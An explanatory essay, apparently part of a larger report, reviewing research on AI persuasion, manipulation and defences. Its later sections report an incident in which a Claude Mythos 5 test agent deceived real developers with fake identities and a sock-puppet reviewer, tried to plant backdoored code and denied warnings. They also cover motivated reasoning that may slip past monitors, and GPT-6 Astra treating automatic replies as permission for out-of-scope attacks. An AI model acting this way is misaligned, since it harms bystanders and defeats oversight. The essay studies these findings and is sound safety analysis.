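Other teams have also found large effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The experiments measured the share of people who supported a policy afterwards, rather than the average rating. For a proposal to charge illegal immigrants the same lower college fees as state residents, a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points and an advertisement by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage persuaded 13.6% of people, compared with about 6% for an advertisement.

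The comparison favours the chatbots somewhat. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the AI. The minimum-wage advertisement also failed to play, so its figure comes from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. But campaigns have to choose between advertisements and chatbots as they are. In the first experiment, no chatbot refused to argue the side it was given.

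Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. On immigration, the gap between them was under four points, smaller than the gap between the average chatbot and the advertisement. Chen and colleagues also found that instructing a model to use facts can make it less persuasive. When they gave GPT-4.1 the exact instruction from the 2025 study, its effect was 12.7 points instead of 17.1. The link between information and persuasion may therefore depend on the model, or on how it interprets the instruction.

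People seem harder to persuade when they already know a lot about the choice. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. In the United States, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by less than 2. Still, Tadepalli notes that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

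In older experiments, AI was at most slightly more persuasive than people. A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies published since 2023 and found no significant difference overall. According to Tadepalli, the results varied widely, mostly because of differences in the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. This fits the later findings fairly well. A single message removes much of the AI's advantage, because a person can spend as much time as they like on it and make it as long as the AI's.

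Nearly all of this research used typed text, but in one experiment an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans to argue about politics. According to a report in the Russian newspaper Век, *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), male and female AI voices were about equally persuasive, and the result depended on the topic and the person who answered. Speech would be a good test of whether speed explains AI's persuasiveness, since an AI can't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow.

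### Getting people to do something

Changing people's opinions is of limited use to an AI that needs them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. The study involved 14,779 British adults, and the petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation.

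Talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in a September 2025 experiment and by 19.7 points in a March 2026 experiment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that the share rose from about 21% to about 40% across all 14,779 people. That increase matches only the March experiment, in which most of the AI's instructions were about getting people to act.

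Those instructions came in eight kinds. One was to help people plan when and how they would sign, another was to lead them through a series of small commitments, and another was to make them imagine regretting doing nothing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the techniques as it saw fit added 23.7 points.

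The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, although with only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate link could have gone undetected. The two effects also appeared in different people, with opinions changing mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition and the extra signatures coming mainly from those who already did. The AI was largely getting people to do something they already approved of, which is easier than getting them to do something they would refuse.

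In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

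Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the study overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. The company's records support that doubt. Over those seven years it raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and the donors gave their own money rather than a bonus they had just received from a researcher. The AI was better at persuading people to give pennies, but nobody has run the same comparison with donations of £36.

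The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, covering dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Much of that total comes from the experiments described above, so the review doesn't independently confirm their results. Faisal reports that most participants were paid adults who had agreed to take part, so the review shows what AI can do in tests, not how often it influences people in daily life.

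None of the actions in these experiments required much of people or hurt anyone. Signing a charity's petition is very different from giving away a password or making an unauthorised bank transfer, and it would be unethical to run an experiment in which an AI talked people into serious harm. The evidence on the actions that matter most to the argument about power is therefore likely to stay indirect.

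### Manipulation

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion in general. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of steering people towards one choice. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. A control group read cards that were just as one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds beyond biased reading. Afterwards, participants could commit themselves to an action and put money behind their choice.

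The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and actions changed. The model manipulated people when told to, and its conversations changed what they believed and did. But using the techniques more often didn't consistently lead to more success, and the results varied by subject and country.

A developer can count a model's manipulative sentences before releasing it, but the count would be a poor guide to how much the model will influence people. The measure of success is also imperfect because it includes every change of mind, and some people may have changed their minds because of the model's honest arguments.

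A smaller experiment had similar results. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss either a purchase or a personal problem with one of three chatbots. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering people towards a bad choice, and one had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. Among people discussing a purchase, about 60% moved towards the bad choice with either manipulative chatbot, against 36% with the neutral one. For personal problems, it was about 42% against 13%. The list of tactics made no difference. The percentages are rough with so few people, but the model apparently needed only a hidden aim to find its own ways of manipulating them.

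AI may also be good at getting information out of people. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI described games with 16,000 players who had an incentive to keep a secret if they thought their partner was an AI. AISI called AI systems superhuman at extracting the secrets. These games resemble social engineering more than policy debates do, although a player who gives away a secret loses much less than an employee who gives away a password.

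An AI can easily be made to hide that it is an AI. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being one in close to 90% of cases, but in under 5% once the researchers added one sentence telling it never to do so. In an unauthorised study, researchers in Zurich ran GPT-4o under false identities on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch writes that its accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test, where the model had no false identity, contractors placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile. The false identities may explain some of that difference, but the two tests used different judges and measures, so it is impossible to say how much.

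### Eight weeks of hints

People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them have a chance to resist. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an AI that did not disclose its aim. They built a chatbot much like commercial ones and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more.

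During those eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hints moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hints would have changed the vote by one percentage point, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

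The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Lack of opportunity explains only part of the result, though. Among people who received at least one of the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities weren't more persuaded.

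The hints contained a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. This fits the explanation that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information, since a chatbot can't give many facts about basic income while helping someone plan a holiday. People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

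The effects measured in other experiments may be larger than they would be among ordinary voters. Researchers in the same project also tried an open conversation about basic income on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and found effects of 0.56 standard deviations with a DeepSeek model and 0.82 with Claude. The effect on the registered voters was only 0.36. The two tests weren't identical, but most of the experiments described above recruited Prolific users, who may be easier to persuade than the average voter, or more willing to read long messages.

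### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, most of GPT-4o's effect on people's views wore off within a month, with between 36% and 42% remaining. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, about 1% of it would be left after five months.

Some of the effect does seem to last. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people who had talked with an AI, a debater or another persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 15% remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that most of an AI's effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The lasting part is also some evidence that people weren't just telling the researchers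 what they wanted to hear.

Changes in people's beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in their opinions about policy. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. But when participants in the Save the Children experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier persuasion by the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

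The fading matters less when an AI needs the effect to last only a few minutes, as when it wants one person to approve one payment. It matters more in a campaign for votes, which has to keep people persuaded until election day. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated open conversations would accumulate.

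## Whether persuasive skill becomes influence in the real world

If AI can out-argue champion debaters, any political party or intelligence agency can now rent a better persuader than the people it employs. In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for the effects of such persuasion in elections and on social media and found almost none.

In that month's American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign propaganda hasn't done much better. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations used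 ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. AI-generated advertisements differ from other advertisements mainly in costing less to make, and they can't answer a viewer's objections the way the chatbots in the experiments did. The OpenAI report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. Polling errors have many causes, and if chatbots changed the votes of 1,000 people in a million, no poll would detect it.

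Some evidence also goes against Tadepalli's premise. The Zurich researchers' AI accounts changed minds on a real forum, though people go there to invite arguments. The AI Security Institute lists recent reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. It adds that these cases don't show how effective AI's influence is. Successful fraud is also hard to count, because the victims of the best frauds don't know about them. Swinging an election is harder to hide, so the premise looks sound for mass politics but much less certain for fraud.

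### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants have already agreed to pay attention and they trust the chatbot by default. A door-to-door canvasser, by contrast, has to get people's attention before they close the door.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. In the petition study, talking with an AI produced up to about 19 extra signatures per 100 conversations. Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000 people and only 1 in 100 agrees to talk:

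1,000 × 0.01 × 0.19 ≈ 2 extra signatures

The figure of 1 in 100 is realistic. Before a 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting one candidate had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and it told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 had responded. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, similarly reports that 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. One midterm campaign that Tadepalli cites did slightly better. Vector Political, which sells such chatbots, gave a much higher reply rate in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

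| Case | Share who replied or agreed to talk | Extra signatures per 1,000 contacted, at 19 per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin court election | 0.9% | 1.7 |
| People asked to talk politics (Huxiu) | 0.9% | 1.7 |
| Midterm campaign (Tadepalli) | 1.7% | 3.2 |
| Vector Political's estimate (WNYC) | 5–10% | 10–19 |

Vector Political also said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. A reply also doesn't always lead to a ten-minute conversation. The company estimates that only 10% to 20% of people who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts, so most of the numbers in the last column are probably too high.

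Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argued for calm in September in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that a chatbot needs $48 to $75 to persuade one voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000, which is still far from controlling an electorate.

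LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports a similar worry among researchers on the large 2025 study of 19 models, who noted that the long, information-dense conversations that make AI most persuasive may also be the hardest to get in real life.

A company already has the attention of people who use its chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to stop one candidate for mayor, and Claude told her which of his opponents to vote for. Such requests are rare, though. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or roughly 25, users asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a week would still get 100,000 such requests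 weekly. Velez and colleagues note that people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

### Trust, rivals and slow adoption

Even a message that gets attention may not persuade people if it comes from a stranger. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that a post from a stranger with no followers changed anyone's mind.

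An AI label doesn't always reduce trust, though. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. People may resist persuasion more when the subject is their vote or their savings.

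An AI can also influence people by imitating someone they already trust. In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals had used AI to imitate the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The criminals didn't need a brilliant argument, because the worker already trusted the people they were imitating.

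In politics, rival messages may cancel each other out. If one side's chatbot moves a voter 10 points and the other side's moves them back 9, the voter has moved only 1 point, even though both chatbots outperformed the champion debaters. Most experiments leave out the second conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) included one, and found that a later correction reversed the effect of a chatbot that had argued for a conspiracy theory. However, cancellation between AIs can't explain much about the midterms, because one party did nearly all of the AI spending.

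Slow adoption is another possible reason, and the only one that would go away with time alone. Convos, a company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, helped 10 campaigns in its first year. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that target when WNYC reported on it. In business, Linch finds that people in persuasion-heavy jobs use AI about as much as other office workers do, and much less than programmers do. If AI were already as good at selling as it is at coding, companies that depend on sales should have adopted it quickly.

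Partly for this reason, Linch rates AI persuasion lower outside experiments than in them. Linch's scale has four crude tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans (such as Zhou Enlai at diplomacy), and anything meaningfully better than the best humans. In October 2026 Linch placed AI between the median person and the median professional, using a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and founding movements. The experiments alone suggested professional level or above, but Linch gave more weight to how little AI persuasion seemed to have changed the world. Two months later Linch rated the two settings separately, placing AI between the median professional and the best humans in experiments, and between the median person and the median professional outside them.

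The lower rating depends on confusing skill with use. If few people have tried to sell houses with an AI, we can't infer much about how well it would do from a lack of AI-sold houses. Still, nobody has demonstrated the broader skills, and an agent trying to gain power would need those more than the ability to win a ten-minute debate.

### How far above humans persuasion could go

In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that many people, possibly including himself, would get "one-shotted" by super-persuasive superintelligences. He seems to have meant a message that overrides judgement. Linch calls this a cognitive exploit, by analogy with the inputs hackers use to take over a program.

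None of the persuasion experiments found anything like this. Even the AI that beat the debaters shifted people's views by only about 14 points out of 100. According to LSE, the researchers on the 2025 study expected psychology to limit how far people will go in what they believe.

Manipulating people is also harder to rehearse than hacking. A hacker can try an exploit thousands of times on a private copy of a program, then use it on every computer running the same version. A manipulator has no copy of a particular finance director to practise on, and what works on her may fail on her deputy. The manipulator could practise on an AI trained on her emails to imitate her, but the imitation would have to be very good for the practice to be useful.

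A more modest idea is that AI could become somewhat better than the best politicians and talk to everybody at once. A politician who held fifty ten-minute conversations every day would need 55 years to talk to a million people. An AI with enough computing power could do it in ten minutes, if they all agreed to talk. It could also promise each person something different, although voters and journalists could notice this by comparing what they were told.

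How persuasive AI can become depends a lot on practice. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues that persuasion could improve a lot, because some strategies work only after they have been extensively refined for a particular kind of target. No human has the time or data for this, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. However, it also has to find out what worked. A shop's chatbot can learn within minutes whether the customer bought the shoes, while a political chatbot may never learn how someone voted. On this reasoning, AI should become superhuman at sales well before diplomacy, where there are few negotiations and the results take years to appear.

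An AI could also influence a person through the people and media around them. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that influences a decision-maker, their close allies, their constituents and their social media feeds at the same time. Its author doubts that the truth would prevail, since people rarely change their minds when many people they trust believe something else. Democracies have survived politicians' dependence on advisers who know more than they do and have their own biases. But human advisers often disagree with each other, whereas a minister, her staff and her critics may all get the same wrong answer if they consult the same model.

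### Long relationships with chatbots

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable recruits users who believe it is their boyfriend. Real users do become attached to chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes studies in which people sought an AI's company more over time while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots produced the strongest attachment, so developers can't prevent it just by removing the most effusive behaviour.

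Some users have also acted on a chatbot's behalf. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it again in February 2026, despite more protests. Other users came to believe that GPT-4o contained a conscious persona. Adele Lopez, who collected such cases in 2025, described people posting manifestos the chatbot had written, campaigning for AI rights, and sharing prompts meant to make the same persona appear in other people's chats.

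A vulnerable person may act on a chatbot's false claims. In March 2025, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking was impaired by a stroke set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell on the way and later died.

These cases show that a chatbot can get people to campaign, recruit and travel, but not that it did so as part of a plan. The protesters were defending something they liked, and the personas look more like an agreeable model playing along with its users than an AI gathering followers. The protests also kept GPT-4o available for only six more months.

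There is little experimental evidence that familiarity makes a chatbot much more persuasive. In Velez and colleagues' study, participants' trust in their chatbot rose slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In the third week, the researchers paid them to discuss social media with it, and for half of them the chatbot secretly presented a more favourable view. That group's opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect lasted, but it was less than half of what an openly persuasive stranger achieved on basic income. The comparison is only rough because the topics and instructions differed. Planning trips with a chatbot for three weeks is also very different from confiding in one for a year.

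### Defences

Buterin suggested that people could protect themselves with their own AIs. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea. In the study, 120 people made four decisions while talking to an AI: choosing a job candidate, deciding how much file access to give a coding assistant, picking a business strategy, and investing in a fund. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warden was an older, weaker model than the one it watched.

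People made the choice the manipulative AI pushed 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some would have made that choice anyway, so the AI's influence accounts for only part of the 65.4%. The warden helped least in the hiring decision, where the 19-point drop could have been due to chance. In a further 16,212 conversations, all between AIs, wardens cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%.

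The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice. If all decisions matter equally, the warden prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes about 9 per 100 honest ones. It therefore does more harm than good once honest conversations outnumber manipulative ones by more than four to one, as they surely do for most people. A warden is thus better suited to a bank's payments desk than to everyday chat. Some false alarms were harmless, though. People who refused the honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the particular files it needed.

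Developers can also restrict what the AI says. Costello and colleagues had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such an instruction protects people only from models whose operators want them to be accurate. Someone running their own copy of a model can leave it out, and a misaligned AI might ignore it.

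Velez and colleagues recommend audits for widely used chatbots. Hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can regularly send it the same questions and check whether its answers change. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and users noticed without an audit. But an auditor can't see the private messages that an agent sends to one chosen person. The target's own knowledge may help in that case, since Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people who know how AI models work are less susceptible to them.

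### A few well-placed people

Most obstacles to mass persuasion do much less to protect individual targets. For example, an administrator whose job is to answer requests can't ignore them all, and no rival campaign will send her the opposite message.

An AI trying to get access to a company's servers can also try to trick many administrators. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. But a failed attempt may make someone suspicious enough to report it. If 5% of attempts lead to a report that ends the whole campaign, the AI's chance of succeeding before it is stopped is at most 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or about 29%, however many people it approaches. Getting staff to report odd requests could therefore help more than making each of them slightly harder to fool.

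Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression program installed on many servers. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the volunteer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained shared control and added a back door. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer investigated why his logins were taking half a second too long and discovered the back door before it had spread widely. An AI could run the same scheme on thousands of volunteers at once, at least until the first discovery made the others wary.

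Powerful people have protections that survey participants lack, such as staff, lawyers, second signatures and long experience of lobbyists. Researchers can't easily measure how well these work, because too few people hold posts such as finance minister. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 15% with reasonable reliability, an experiment needs about 140 people in each of two groups. An average shift of ten points among online volunteers is weak evidence of whether a particular minister would sign a particular order.

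The closest experiments use ordinary people and smaller requests. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues had an AI look up 101 participants online and write each a personal email with a link. About 54% clicked, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. In Wachowiak and colleagues' file-access test, which is even closer to social engineering, a warden cut the coding assistant's success by 39 points. Participants in that test had no real employer data to protect and no colleague nearby to ask.

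## Whether AI agents deceive people without being told to

In most experiments on persuasion, including Google DeepMind's on manipulation, researchers tell the AI what to persuade people to believe or do. An agent that used deception to gain power would have to start lying without such instructions. Until the summer of 2026, nearly all the evidence on whether agents do this came from invented scenarios. Then the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that an agent it was testing had spent a day and a half deceiving strangers on the internet.

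### The July 2026 incident

AISI tested how well AI models can break into computer networks. It gave each agent a simulated network and told it to find a piece of hidden data, called the flag. According to OpenAI (2026), which made one of the models, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. The agents had access to the real internet so that they could download tools, but nobody told them what else they could do there, or that they shouldn't trick people. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers, filters that normally block hacking.

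One agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the agent searched the internet for words related to the exercise and found two software developers who had no connection to AISI. One of them maintained a program and decided which changes went into it. The agent planned to get harmful code into that program because it mistakenly believed that a computer inside the exercise would then install it.

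The agent researched both developers and worked out when the maintainer was likely to be online. It then offered the maintainer a fix for a real bug, with the harmful code hidden inside, and wrote that it had checked the change and believed it was ready. It also emailed both developers under invented names.

A member of the public grew suspicious, opened the code in a secure environment and warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also used a second account, posing as another user, to say it had reviewed the code and seen nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.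 The maintainer refused the change about 34 hours after the agent began.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

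There were fewer than 19 separate deceptions, because most of the 19 actions were part of the one long attempt to deceive the maintainer, and neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, as OpenAI describes them, involved lying to a person. Counting runs gives a better measure of how often agents broke the rules. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), while the other five models never did in 44 runs between them. Even these rates are uncertain, because AISI hasn't established that it tested the models under the same conditions, and the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

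AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert. The agent used the same trick as Jia Tan's supporters in the XZ Utils case, but without first earning the maintainer's trust, and it kept denying something anyone could check by reading the code. So the incident is better evidence that an agent will try to deceive people than that it is good at deception.

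The affair seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, though Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether it was. A government body published an account of its own security failure, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing its own product's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

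### How much of this the test itself explains

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no filters. He is right that these conditions made the attack possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose to do it. Removing a filter doesn't give a model a reason to invent a second reviewer. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to behave well, and AISI wrote that it hadn't previously been clear that a model with such training needed to be told not to deceive bystanders.

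The task itself explains more of the deception. AISI had told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in an attack exercise, and such experts routinely use deception. Human testers also send fake emails, but to their client's staff and with the client's permission. A model trained on thousands of accounts of such work might learn the tricks more easily than the rules about consent. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often an agent would lie while booking hotels or doing a company's accounts.

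Some of the runs were also harder than AISI intended, because a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could find the flag only by going beyond the task's limits. This pressure probably pushes agents towards stranger solutions, as it does people. But AISI adds that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### Did the agent know the people were real?

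During the attack, Mythos 5 called the developers "personas", as if AISI had made them up. If it sincerely believed this, it thought it was tricking fictional characters rather than real people. AISI spent the next three months investigating whether it did believe this, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the agent had been relying on just before it offered the harmful code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked it about the situation instead of letting it continue.

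With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. People would normally put such an order in the instructions, which a model might take more seriously than its own notes. Still, the results make it unlikely that an honest mistake is the whole explanation.

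The excuses Mythos 5 gave were also bad. Asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that a profile mentioning AI coding tools must be bait, although many programmers use such tools and say so. It sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign of fakery, although that was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A careless reasoner would sometimes have erred in the other direction. Less capable Claude models made these errors less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that allowed it to continue.

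This differs from the failing in Bostrom's scenario, where an AI knows exactly what it is doing and hides it. This failing may be harder to catch in one respect, because a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for bad intentions will find a sincere-sounding explanation of why nobody is getting hurt. Anthropic thinks its own monitor would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents for this reason.

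Much of the evidence comes from what models write about themselves, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Asking a model a direct question may also make it more careful than it was while working. In the same way, people can answer an ethics exam honestly and then cut corners at work.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated projects

In September 2026, AISI tested whether the July behaviour was limited to one model. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put three OpenAI models through simulated security exercises, again with the filters off. Another AI stood in for the internet and everyone on it, so no real person was involved.

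The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran most of them five times. The model typically received instructions naming the networks it could attack and a summary in which everything it had tried so far had failed. The suggested next steps didn't mention outside software projects. GPT-6 Astra still tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Its methods included creating false identities, making harmless contributions before the harmful one, and posting from fake accounts to dispute accurate security warnings. The 29% figure counts attempted attacks, most of which involved deceiving somebody, so it only approximates the rate of deception.

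Astra also asked for permission, which the older models never did. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, it asked at least once in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, telling it to go on to the next step using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Developers would want an agent to ask first, but asking doesn't protect anyone if the agent treats any reply as approval.

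When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, full attacks in those ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of the behaviour therefore depended on a gap in the rules. The title of Markovic (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, refers to the remaining attacks, which do matter. A company that ran 1,000 tasks like these with the clearer wording would still get about 80 attacks, although ordinary tasks are much less likely to provoke one than scenarios chosen for that purpose.

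The biggest reason to doubt these results is that Astra often noticed it was in a simulation. In 89% of a later set of runs, it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Lying to a character you know to be fictional isn't deceit, so the true rate of deception with real people could be much lower. However, Astra sometimes attacked targets it had just described as probably real. It also once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters, which looks rather like Mythos 5's excuses.

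### Comparing eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models, and recorded the main reason each gave in its reasoning when it held back.

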